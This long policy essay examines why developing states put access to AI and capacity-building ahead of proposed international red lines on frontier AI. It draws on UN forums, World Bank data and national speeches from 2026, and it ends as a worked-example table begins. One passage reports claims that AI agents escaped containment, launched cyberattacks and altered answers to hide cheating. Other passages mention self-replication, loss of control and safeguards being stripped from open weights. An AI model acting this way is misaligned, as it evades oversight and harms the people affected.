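# Developing states' priorities and their resistance to international prohibitions on frontier AI

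## The proposed limits, their authors and the states asked to accept them

Since 2023, governments have negotiated over artificial intelligence (AI) at the United Nations and at a series of international summits. Scientists, campaign groups and some governments, mostly European, have called for these talks to set limits on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these models. Many developing states have instead asked for access to the technology, help with the skills and institutions it requires, and a part in writing the rules.

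In September 2025 more than 200 public figures signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter asking governments to agree on enforceable prohibitions by the end of 2026. Ten months later the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, where Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 (G77) and China, the main negotiating coalition of developing states at the UN. The Group of 77 (2026) called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and proposed four lines of work, none of which was a limit on frontier models. The *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) by the South Centre, a think tank run jointly by developing countries, contains almost the same sentence. Several governments want both data centres and a ban on autonomous killing, so a state's response depends largely on which kind of limit is proposed.

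### What a limit on AI can forbid

The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines define a red line as a specific prohibition on an AI use or behaviour that is too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Debate about international limits often conflates bans on uses, bans on behaviours and ceilings on capability. These restrict different people, and a state may have good reason to accept one while refusing another.

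A ban on a use restricts whoever deploys the system, which may still be capable of that use. The campaign's examples include weapons that kill without meaningful human control, delegating nuclear launch decisions to AI, and social scoring. A country with no AI industry can pass such a ban and apply it to its own army, police and firms.

A ban on a behaviour requires the developer to build a system that never acts in a certain way, whatever its user tells it, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or copying itself without human permission. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, uses surveillance to show how this differs from a ban on a use. A use ban forbids anyone to deploy a capable system to watch public spaces, while a behaviour ban requires that the system be unable to watch them, even when doing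 so would help with a user's legitimate task.

Behaviour bans are harder to write and much harder to satisfy. Self-replication involves identifiable actions, so a test for it is at least imaginable. "Power-seeking" is harder to define, because a system that asks for more computing time to finish a harmless job is, in some sense, seeking power. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a series of meetings between leading AI scientists, puts the burden on developers to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines. According to the essay on the OECD site, developers of current language models probably could not do this. If regulators took the requirement literally, a behaviour ban might therefore keep today's models off the market until someone found a different way to build them.

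At that point it works much like a ceiling on capability, which stops development past a certain level whatever the system's intended use. The campaign classes its self-replication example as a behaviour, but the wording would prohibit developing any system *capable* of replicating or significantly improving itself without human authorisation, which is a limit on what a system can do.

Most proposed ceilings measure a model's capability indirectly, by the amount of computation used to train it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes several with a threshold above which only a joint international laboratory could build models. One sets that threshold at 10²³ operations (the individual arithmetic steps of training) and another at 10²⁴. California's 2025 law on frontier AI counts a model as "frontier" only above 10²⁶, a thousand times the first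 threshold and a hundred times the second, so the two proposed ceilings would affect far more than the few leading companies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes draft treaty language meant to stop anyone from building AI that far exceeds human ability, although it describes its numerical thresholds as guesses.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a scenario in which the NATO members and China agree to cap training computation and then press other states to join. The cap would slow progress but not stop it, because better data and algorithms would continue to improve models. Finke also recommends that a signatory be able to withdraw at four months' notice, in case an outside state acquires enough chips to catch up. The notice period is short so that the signatories have time to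 stay ahead of that state.

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a signatory of the Global Call, proposed that developers commit to common limits and not cross them until they can monitor AI behaviour better. He suggested measuring the limits partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objected that companies' models split words into different numbers of pieces, so naively comparing their per-piece scores would be misleading. Pachocki's limits would be an industry standard rather than a rule made by states, and developing states would have no say in setting them.

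Outside the two countries that build frontier models, lawmakers have so far mostly chosen to ban certain uses of AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Prohibitions on what people do with AI outnumbered prohibitions on what a system can do by nearly four to one. The sample includes the European Union and several rich countries, so it does not represent the developing world, but the reason for the pattern probably applies there too. These governments have to regulate models built by foreign companies that they can neither license nor tax, so they regulate what people do on their own territory.

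### Who proposed the limits

Three organisations set up the Global Call for AI Red Lines, according to its launch release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025): the French Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in Paris; The Future Society, a non-profit with staff in several parts of the world; and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel peace laureate, announced the call at the UN on 22 September 2025, when some 70 organisations backed it. By 2026 the campaign reported support from more than 300 prominent individuals and over 90 organisations.

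The organisers deliberately endorse no particular red line and want scientists and diplomats to work out the definitions. They are firmer about the form of a future treaty, which they say should contain a clear list of prohibitions, provide for verification that outsiders can audit, and create an independent oversight body, perhaps along the lines of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The campaign does not list its supporters by country, so it is harder to establish where they come from. Judging by names and known headquarters, about sixteen of the roughly 100 organisations on its list are based in developing countries other than China. Eight of these are in South and Southeast Asia, among them the Center for Media Research in Nepal and AI Safety Vietnam. Five are African, including Gambia Participates and the digital-rights group Paradigm Initiative, and three are Latin American. Another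 four organisations on the list are Chinese, including the AI company Z.ai. Most of the rest are European or North American.

The 65 people whom the campaign features most prominently show a similar balance. Seven have spent at least part of their careers in Latin America, Africa or the Philippines, including former presidents of Colombia and Peru and an adviser to Nigeria's education minister. Four work at Chinese institutions. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* also lists a judge of Senegal's supreme court and a technology ambassador from Brazil's foreign ministry, alongside dozens of employees of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. All of them signed as individuals, and no government appears on either list.

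"Prohibitions framed by leading powers" is a poor description of these proposals. Days after the launch, Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) judged it unlikely that the United States and China would slow down to enact red lines. A year later, Norway and Finland led a call by 21 countries for control of frontier models, but the United States, China and India did not sign, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. China's message at the Geneva meeting was closer to the G77's. In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Remarks on "Bridging AI Divides"* (2026), China's ambassador asks for universal benefit and for the UN to remain the main channel.

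One exception is a use ban framed by two leading powers. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Finke's imagined treaty would also fit the phrase. A diplomat from a poor country might reply that the distinction between a government in Washington and a campaign run from Paris and Berkeley matters less to her. She would be partly right, because the people behind the red-lines campaign are mostly from rich countries, even though the strongest states do not support it.

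The campaign's deadline is about to pass. On 24 November 2026, five weeks before the deadline, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that the UN Secretary-General had made a new appeal with a new twelve-month timeframe.

### The states of the Global South

"Global South" is a loose name for the developing states of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific. They negotiate together on some subjects, but they have no common AI policy, and their circumstances differ enormously. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, sort them by what each state is able to do (its infrastructure, research, capital, skills and regulators) and by what it wants from AI policy. They arrive at four types:

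| Type | Main aim | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Direct AI towards development goals | Most African Union members |
| Rule-balancing | Adapt outside safety and compliance rules | The Southeast Asian states of ASEAN |
| Sovereignty-shaping | Build technological and regulatory autonomy | India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates |
| External-embedding | Work through regional and UN frameworks | Caribbean and Pacific island states |

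India has a huge domestic market, its own digital public infrastructure and a seat in most of the important forums. It can realistically hope to build models and shape standards, so a limit on AI capability could deprive it of something it expects to have. Barbados has no such prospect. Caribbean states rely on templates from UNESCO and on their regional organisation, CARICOM, to gain attention and development finance, and a country as small as Barbados may benefit more from a ready-made international rule than from the freedom to write its own.

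Kenya and Nigeria both fall under the development-first heading. Cai and Guan put internet use at about 35 percent in Kenya and 41 percent in Nigeria, compared with more than 95 percent in Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates. With over half the population offline in both countries, getting people connected comes before most other AI questions. Microsoft has been expanding its cloud business in Kenya, which gives the country an early interest in the terms on which foreign firms supply computing. Nigeria has roughly four times as many people, so its home market could give it more bargaining power as more of them come online.

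Cai and Guan's typology is useful, but it can mislead because it explains a state's policy mainly by its capability. Schwab and colleagues found Kenya and Nigeria drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in their sample, whereas the typology might lead one to expect light regulation from development-first states. Poor infrastructure evidently does not rule out support for strict rules on foreign companies. Cai and Guan are also noticeably favourable towards China's diplomacy, though the four types depend little on that view.

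Cai and Guan doubt that these states will form a third pole beside the great powers, and expect looser alliances on single issues, such as affordable computing power or data in local languages. More capable states care about industrial competitiveness and influence over standards, while less capable ones care about infrastructure and finance.

### Two kinds of forum

UN bodies are open to every member state. In the General Assembly, each of the 193 members has one vote. A text passes by consensus when nobody calls for a vote, though delegations often record their reservations straight afterwards. A state that objects can force a vote but has no veto. The G77 has more than 130 members, so a resolution that they oppose as a group will fail. However, the resolutions that the Assembly adopts are recommendations. Cai and Guan observe that developing states have the most voice where rules are least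 binding, and the least influence in the technical standards bodies and export-control arrangements whose rules have force.

The host of a summit chooses which governments to invite and largely sets the theme. A government that dislikes the declaration can decline to sign, and the others issue the text without it. At the 2024 Seoul summit, 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement committing them to identify risk thresholds for frontier AI. A group of that size can agree on something more specific than the whole UN membership could, but it represents far fewer people. Summit declarations are not legally binding.

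The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines suggested that by the end of 2026 either the General Assembly could invite negotiations on red lines or a coalition of willing states could start treaty talks on its own. For the second route, they cited the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, which middle powers and campaign groups achieved without the largest military powers.

The Global Dialogue belongs to the UN side. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* quotes its mandate, which ties discussion of AI governance to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and to closing digital divides. The campaign had hoped that the July 2026 meeting would produce an outcome document with clear and verifiable red lines. Delegations from 163 countries attended. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, the result was a summary by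 the co-chairs, El Salvador and Estonia, in which the need to bridge AI divides was a recurring theme.

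## Unequal access to AI and the priorities it produces

The "AI divides" in the co-chairs' summary are gaps between countries in computing power, data, skills and institutions. Even most rich countries cannot build a frontier model. The poorest states also lack reliable electricity, internet connections and officials with time to follow AI. These basic shortages probably do more than the inability to build a frontier model to explain why so many governments put access first.

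### Who owns the chips and builds the models

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its first findings in July 2026. Nearly half of its 40 experts come from developing countries other than China, and one of its co-chairs is Maria Ressa, who announced the red-lines campaign. The panel reported that in 2025 the United States had 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15 percent, and the rest of the world had 10 percent. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions 35, and everyone else 13. Private companies built 91 percent of these models, so they also made most of the decisions about safeguards and release.

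"The rest of the world" includes Germany and Japan as well as Malawi, so the developing countries' share of computing power must be well below 10 percent. A newcomer would also have to buy from near-monopolies, each with at least 80 percent of its market. ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the chips, and Nvidia in the United States designs most of those used for AI.

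Cost alone would keep most states from developing frontier AI. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) projects that five American companies will spend more than $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. That is more than Argentina's annual output and nearly twice South Africa's. The Bank advises most developing countries to adopt existing tools first, then adapt them to local conditions, and leave frontier models to the few that can afford them.

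According to the Scientific Panel, most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Government experts who do examine these models mostly see the test data that developers choose to share.

### Use, electricity and skills

According to the World Bank, almost a quarter of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT by April 2025. In middle-income countries the share was 5.8 percent for the richer half of the group and 4.7 percent for the poorer half, and in low-income countries it was only 0.7 percent. These figures are more than a year and a half old and cover only one product. They also exclude people who are offline, so the gap between whole populations is wider.

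User counts are more encouraging than usage rates. Middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch, and in 2025 more than half the users of four leading chatbots lived in developing countries. The counts and the rates can both be right because middle-income countries have very large populations, but neither is very encouraging for a country like Malawi.

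The gap in AI use is surprisingly small among established businesses. In 2026 the Bank surveyed firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, with samples ranging from 358 firms in Jordan to 1,355 in India. About a fifth of the small firms used AI chatbots in their operations, compared with a quarter in the United States. But the survey covered only formal firms with at least five employees, in manufacturing, construction and services. It excluded farms and the self-employed, who make up more than half of all workers in low-income and lower-middle-income countries.

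Lack of electricity and connectivity is a bigger obstacle to using AI than the price of software. The price of processing a million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) with a model about as good as the first ChatGPT fell from around $20 in late 2022 to seven cents two years later. Schools without power cannot benefit from this drop, and in sub-Saharan Africa 32 percent of rural schools lack regular electricity and 68 percent lack a consistent internet connection.

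The AI tools that do reach developing countries often suit local conditions poorly. In Nigeria, a medical tool trained on data from rich countries recommended far too many laboratory tests. Software that screens for a diabetic eye disease rejected more than a fifth of the images nurses took, because the lighting in their clinics differed from that in its training data. In India, by contrast, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for the same disease. The Scientific Panel attributes that success partly to an existing care network, which made sure patients received treatment afterwards. Cases like these help explain why governments ask for capacity-building as well as access.

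Governments in developing states are themselves short of capacity. The World Bank found that by June 2026 more than 80 countries had published a national AI strategy, including over half of high-income countries but only one of the 25 low-income countries, Rwanda. This is a crude measure of capacity, since a government can publish a strategy and ignore it, but producing one requires at least a few officials to have worked on the subject. The UN's trade and development body found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, were absent from the major discussions of AI governance, a count the Scientific Panel repeats.

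### What AI could add to poor economies

In August 2026 the World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) said that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. It made this conditional on governments first closing their gaps in electricity, connectivity, skills and institutions, which poor countries have spent decades trying to close.

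The case for optimism about AI in developing states rests first on their shortage of experts. Sub-Saharan Africa had 2.9 physicians for every 10,000 people in 2019, against a world average of 16.7, and training a doctor takes most of a decade. Software that lets a nurse read a scan could give a clinic some of a specialist's skill almost at once. In Ghana, a mathematics tutor that works by text message on basic phones produced nearly a year's worth of extra learning over eight months, for about five dollars per pupil.

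The World Bank's growth estimates are much more modest than its headline. In its most optimistic scenario for the 2020s, AI raises potential growth (the rate an economy can sustain) from 4.1 to 4.9 percent a year in developing countries and from 1.2 to 3.6 percent in advanced economies. Because the gain is three times as large in advanced economies, an AI boom could make developing countries richer while slowing the rate at which they catch up.

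On current trends, the Bank expects the productivity benefit in advanced economies to be more than double that in developing ones. It attributes about two-thirds of the difference to wider adoption in advanced economies, and the rest presumably reflects the mix of jobs. For a finance minister who accepts this estimate, the obvious policy is to promote the use of existing technology, since low use causes most of the shortfall and her government can help increase it.

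She also has less to fear from automation than her counterparts in rich countries. The Bank estimates that generative AI could automate 4.5 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2 percent in high-income countries. It estimates that AI could assist in a further 16.2 percent of jobs in the poorer group. India and the Philippines are more exposed because of their call centres and back-office work. One online freelance platform reported that jobs outsourced to developing countries fell 39 percent in 2025, though other studies have found no effect or even an increase in outsourcing.

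The Bank acknowledges that there is little evidence of these benefits at scale. A review prepared for its report covered 9,762 studies of AI in digital health, of which only 17 gave causal evidence of effects on health, quality of care or efficiency in low-resource settings. In Kenya, an AI business adviser on WhatsApp helped only the small businesses that were already doing well. A government could reasonably respond by asking for more money for trials, which would also be a request for capacity-building.

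### Why access comes first

A government may have no AI company, no testing institute and only a handful of officials to cover all of digital policy. It can already see the harm from exclusion, because its clinics lack doctors and its schools lack power. A catastrophe caused by frontier AI might do far more harm. The Scientific Panel warns that such a catastrophe is possible and that developers lack reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. But specialists disagree about how likely one is, and this government cannot check their claims. It would have to rely on foreign scientists or on the companies that built the models.

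Malawi's diplomats must also decide where their effort will make a difference. If the United States and China capped the training of frontier models, people in Malawi would be safer whether or not Malawi had asked for the cap. But nobody else will ask for reliable power in Malawi's schools. A small delegation therefore has good reason to spend its time on electricity and skills training, even if some of its members think the risk from frontier AI is more serious.

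This reasoning is plausible, but a lack of frontier industry cannot be the whole explanation. Norway and Finland do not build frontier models either, yet they led the 2026 call for control. The difference seems to be how much else a government has to do. Norway and Finland can take electricity and literacy for granted, and they have enough officials to follow several negotiations at once.

A government that gives a ceiling on frontier training low priority might still vote for it. If most developing countries will benefit from AI by adopting and adapting it, as the Bank argues, then the ceiling would forbid something they have no plans to do. A government would need some further reason to resist it actively, such as a belief that the ceiling would eventually restrict its own access to AI.

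### The consultation before the Global Dialogue

The most direct evidence of governments' priorities comes from the consultations held in the months before the Geneva meeting. These drew more than 1,500 written submissions from organisations and individuals, according to IT-Online, a South African technology news site. Governments were the only type of respondent to put capacity-building first, while most other types put safety first.

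The wording of the question makes this result weaker than it sounds. The submissions of the OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich economies, and of a civil-society coalition, in the Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), both reproduce it. It asked which themes "reflect your priorities for urgent action and active engagement by your entity", and respondents could select up to four of seven:

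- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- AI capacity-building
- AI's wider implications, from the social and economic to the linguistic and technical
- interoperability, meaning ways to make different countries' rules work together
- human rights
- transparency and accountability, including oversight by humans
- open-source software, along with openly available data and models

Respondents chose themes without ranking them, so "first" presumably means "chosen most often". A government could choose both capacity-building and safety and still have two choices left. The reported order gives no margins, so safety may have come a close second among governments or a distant fourth. The phrase "active engagement by your entity" may also have encouraged respondents to pick subjects they could work on themselves, and a ministry in a poor country can run a training programme much more easily than it can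 evaluate a frontier model.

None of the seven themes was a limit on frontier AI. Supporters of a treaty banning superintelligence and supporters of a voluntary testing standard would probably both have chosen "safe, secure and trustworthy AI". *UN launches global AI governance dialogue, giving developing nations equal standing*, published by Compare the Cloud, names the private sector among the groups that put safety first, and few companies are likely to have been asking for a ban on their own products.

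The published ranking sorts answers by type of respondent and does not separate rich governments from poor ones, so the split between governments and everyone else should not be treated as a split between South and North. Because submissions came from all of the UN's regional groups, the government total probably includes some European ministries. Capacity-building might have had a larger lead without them, but there is no way to confirm this from the ranking.

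More than half of the written submissions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other group, according to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. If Asian and African organisations account for much of the civil-society total, then many of the respondents who chose safety are based in countries whose governments chose capacity-building. A ministry that wants investment may well disagree about AI with a digital-rights group in the same country that worries about surveillance.

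### What other surveys add

The World Bank sent a survey to authorities in 129 economies, and 57 answered the core questions, 24 of them low-income or lower-middle-income. Asked to what extent various constraints "prevent or limit your government's use of AI" in services delivered to the public, governments in developing countries mostly named skills and connectivity. For AI used inside government offices, they named data as the main obstacle.

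These answers show what kind of capacity the governments lack. They reveal little about attitudes to limits on AI, because the question covered only the obstacles facing a government that wants to use it. Fewer than half of the authorities replied, and those already interested in AI were probably more likely to reply.

Businesses in the six developing countries gave similar answers, citing lack of knowledge and high cost as the main reasons for not using AI. They could choose only one reason from a list that also included privacy and security, so some may have worried about those too.

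According to the Bank, public opinion on AI does not divide along the line between rich and poor countries. Many citizens in Latin America share the worries of citizens in the United States and Europe about lost jobs, energy demand, biased decisions and privacy. African policymakers are enthusiastic about better public services but anxious that AI will widen the digital divide. The comparison is flawed because it sets officials in Africa beside citizens elsewhere, and African voters may not share their governments' enthusiasm. The Bank does not mention loss of control over frontier systems as a leading worry for either group.

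### When weak defences favour limits

A limited ability to respond to cyberattacks can also give a state reason to want limits on frontier AI. The World Bank reports that high-income countries host more than 500 computer security incident response teams, which contain attacks and restore systems afterwards. Only six low-income countries have a team that belongs to the leading international association of such teams. The first figure counts teams and the second counts countries, so the ratio between them means little, but most of the poorest states plainly have very little help to call on.

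Attacks on better-equipped governments suggest what less-equipped states might face. In 2022 Costa Rica declared a national emergency after ransomware, software that locks up data until the victim pays, hit several ministries. In December 2025 hackers used Anthropic's model Claude in attacks on Mexican government agencies and stole 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. AI has also cut the time needed to find an unknown software flaw and write code to exploit it from days to as little as a few minutes.

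The Scientific Panel considers the Global South disproportionately vulnerable to misuse of AI because these countries have fewer local means of limiting the damage. The models' built-in safeguards also protect people there less well, because models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text than in English. Safeguards designed around rich countries' habits may miss a fraud carried out in an East African language through mobile money. Africa also has fewer fact-checkers to counter disinformation. In 2025 it had 66 active fact-checking organisations for 1.5 billion people, while Europe had 139 for half as many people.

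A country in this position has much to gain if developers remove a danger at its source. If developers could comply with a rule that no model may help with a cyberattack, the rule would protect Malawi without requiring it to hire anyone. Building a competent response team takes years, and attacks will come in the meantime. By this reasoning, the states with the least capacity should be among the strongest supporters of bans on dangerous behaviour.

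They may still prefer to ask for the response team, because a model that finds software flaws can help defenders repair them or attackers exploit them. Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos, which found previously unknown flaws in every major web browser on which the company tested it. Restricting such a model to keep it from criminals also keeps it from a ministry in a poor country, unless the developer chooses to give that ministry access.

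Models with downloadable weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) pose a similar problem. They offer a poor country the most independence, because its government can run them on its own machines, keep sensitive data at home and adapt them to local languages, and the developer cannot later cut off access. But they are also the hardest to keep from misuse, because anyone who downloads them can strip out their safeguards, and the developer can neither see this happening nor stop it.

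## The argument that limits on frontier AI would keep latecomers behind

A ban on publishing the weights of the most capable models would leave governments that cannot build their own models dependent on the few companies that can. Officials in several developing states suspect that limits on frontier AI would generally deepen this dependence. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, raised this concern at the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) quotes him as saying that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier development so that safeguards can keep up, and gatekeeping means control by a few states or companies over who may have a technology.

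Spelled out, the argument behind the phrase runs roughly as follows:

1. A few companies in two countries hold most of the world's frontier AI capability.
2. Those companies and their governments will write the limits.
3. The cost of complying will fall hardest on newcomers.
4. Limits on frontier AI will therefore preserve the present order.

Dar came close to making the whole argument, but he made it conditional. Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports him as saying that if a few set the pace while restrictions held others back, existing divides would widen and a safety agenda could turn into a strategy of technological exclusion.

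### How well the premises hold

Hardly anyone disputes that AI capability is concentrated in the United States and China, but people disagree about what follows from this. Clément Delangue runs Hugging Face, an American company that hosts openly shared AI models. He told the Security Council that the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few countries and the rest, and called for more open-source AI as a remedy, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). His business depends on open models, so this advice serves his interests, though it may still be right.

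Germany's foreign minister drew nearly the opposite lesson, which suggests that concern about unequal power can also lead to support for limits. He noted that companies in only two countries held most AI patents and called for common safety requirements for the most capable models, according to IANS's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, the AI scientist who co-chairs the Scientific Panel, listed concentration of power alongside catastrophic misuse and loss of control as dangers that call for international cooperation.

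The premise that leading AI states would write the limits is weaker. The United States has most of the leading companies, but its government currently does not want to write international limits. The White House science adviser warned the Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). President Trump has dismissed concerns about AI risks as a "hoax". The 2026 calls for control came largely from governments without a domestic frontier developer.

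Still, a latecomer has two reasons to worry about who will write the rules. The first is that the companies have much of the expertise needed to write technical standards. At the same Council meeting, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for common tests and a system for verifying commitments. Whoever designs a test has considerable influence over which models pass it. The second is that the leading powers could change their minds and agree on rules between themselves. The Center on International Cooperation lists a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents among that week's developments. A broader deal made in the same way would fit the argument's premise.

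The claim about compliance costs is that a fixed cost takes up a larger share of a smaller developer's budget. Suppose, hypothetically, that a safety evaluation costs every developer $50 million. That would be 0.5% of annual AI spending for a company that spends $10 billion, but 50% for a startup in Lagos or Bengaluru that spends $100 million.

Whether real rules would work like this depends on their details. California's threshold for frontier models is high enough that its frontier rules would not apply to a startup that trains small models. A rule that puts the burden of proof on every developer would be much harder on the startup. Altman said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align, monitor and keep them safe. A company with hundreds of safety researchers can produce such evidence more easily than one with six. *UN Security Council hears AI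 lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bengio called for licensing of frontier AI. A licence could be free to anyone who passes a publicly funded test, or it could require audits and insurance that only a very large company could afford.

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would depend on a further assumption, that the limits would hold latecomers back at least as much as the leaders. A rule that applied only to the most advanced models would, for some years, restrict only the companies that make them.

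### What governments said in September 2026

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's 2026 general debate, the annual round of speeches by national leaders. Four years earlier, five delegations had mentioned it. The Security Council meeting that Dar addressed, held the same week, was the Council's first on the safety of increasingly capable AI. Most of the developing states' speeches contained either conditions on limits or no position on limits, though press reports often treated them as resistance to regulation.

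Pakistan went surprisingly far towards accepting a limit, but it set conditions. Dar said that humans must keep control of the speed and nature of AI's future capabilities, which is close to the idea behind a capability ceiling. He also welcomed the recognition that competitive pressure was driving a race that no one could win safely, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan warns against AI-driven inequality* (2026). In return, he wanted decisions to be made in UN forums open to every state, because everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI and "a handful of companies or capitals" should not decide how to manage them.

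Dar's argument is in some tension with his praise, in the same speech, for the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative that Pakistan is joining as a founding member. Beijing is one of the capitals most likely to be in the handful. But Pakistan already supported restrictions a year earlier, when its defence minister told the Council that AI applications without meaningful human control "should be prohibited" and warned in the same speech against "technological monopoly", according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan pushes for UN oversight of AI* (2025). Pakistan asked the Council for guardrails again in November 2026, Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026) reported.

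The Democratic Republic of the Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries should not simply receive standards and norms that they had too little part in creating. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, also quotes her saying that these countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users" of technology designed elsewhere. In the Assembly, the country's prime minister backed a proposed fund for capacity-building and linked AI infrastructure to critical minerals such as cobalt.

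South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, similarly said that Africa "must have a stake in shaping the rules" for AI, and he tied this to the continent's minerals and to processing more of them at home. Both governments seem to see minerals as leverage. In the passages that Jahangir and Hendrix quote, neither explained what the rules should forbid. A government that objects to being left out of writing the rules could in principle accept a strict limit if it had helped write it.

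Smaller states have less leverage and may have more need of common rules. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted AI governed by "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape", and so assumed that there would be rules. The prime minister of Belize feared dependence on "technologies and rules designed elsewhere", but added that national legislation could not regulate a technology that crosses every border. Belize has fewer than half a million people and could hardly stay outside an international system of rules.

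Bangladesh mostly asked for access. Prime Minister Tarique Rahman did not want the digital divide to become an AI divide, and he called for technology transfer, skills and affordable access to modern technologies. Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, asked who designs AI, who benefits, who bears its risks and who is accountable for harm, but he was speaking as chair of the Assembly's debate, so his questions should not be read as Bangladesh's position. The prime minister's request would conflict with a limit on frontier models only if the limit also restricted what foreign companies may sell to Bangladesh.

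India's statement could cause more trouble for a treaty. According to Business Standard's *Nations should shape own AI ecosystems, says EAM Jaishankar at UNGA* (2026), India's external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, asserted each nation's right to shape its AI ecosystem "with the development of its own models". Taken literally, this rules out any arrangement in which only a joint international laboratory may train large models, but it allows bans on particular uses. It is less clear whether it allows a uniform ceiling on capability. India could still develop its own models up to that level, but Jaishankar did not say how capable those models should be allowed to become.

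He acknowledged the risks, complaining that misuse of AI was "sharpening bias, and diluting mutual respect". Outlook India's *‘Need Greater Inclusion’* (2026) reported that earlier in the week he had asked for greater inclusion of the Global South, while other leaders sought oversight of frontier models. In 2025, the diplomat Sibi George had also told the Security Council on India's behalf that governance and standards should address risks and build trust (George, *UNSC Open Debate on ‘Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security’*, 2025).

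Nigeria used the sharpest language. "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," Vice President Kashim Shettima said on behalf of President Bola Tinubu. In the full speech, reproduced in Premium Times' *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)* (2026), he compared AI to a knife that can kill in an attacker's hands and save a life in a surgeon's, and he attributed much of the anxiety about AI to distrust between people. In the passage on AI, he rejected fear of the technology but did not mention regulation.

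The knife comparison suits a ban on uses quite well, since the law punishes stabbing and allows surgery. It is much less suited to the Security Council's worry of the day before, because a knife can't act by itself. Bengio had told the Council that AI agents built by leading companies had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide cheating.

Other parts of Nigeria's speech are more favourable to international limits than the famous line. Nigeria warns that cyberattacks exploit gaps between national responses and that no nation can fully protect itself from dangers beyond its borders. On climate change, it accepts a demanding limit, net-zero emissions by 2060, while insisting on finance, technology transfer and the right to develop. The UN Secretary-General has compared AI with climate change and said that developing countries should have an equal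 voice on both. If Nigeria approached frontier AI as it does climate change, it might accept a restriction that came with money and allowed for different starting points.

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, did reject regulation in advance. He argued that giving governments control over AI innovation would grant some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create". This sounds like Dar's complaint, but Dar wanted more governments involved in the decision, whereas Milei would object even to a perfectly equal world treaty. Türkiye, at the other end of the range, asked for a UN convention on AI.

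These speeches are limited evidence, because a leader has only a few minutes to cover wars, debt and reform of the Security Council, and may leave out a firm objection to a treaty that nobody has yet put to a vote. The conditions are still informative. They concern who decides, who may build and who gets access, and some designs for a limit would meet them much better than others.

### A worked example with invented numbers

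A small calculation shows how much the design of the limits matters. Suppose one number could measure AI capability. A leading country starts at 100 and grows 50 percent a year, while a follower starts at 20 and grows 40 percent. These figures are invented, as are the rules in the table, which gives the position after five years.

| Rule | Leader | Follower | Leader's multiple of follower |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
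| No limit | 759 | 108 | 7.1 |
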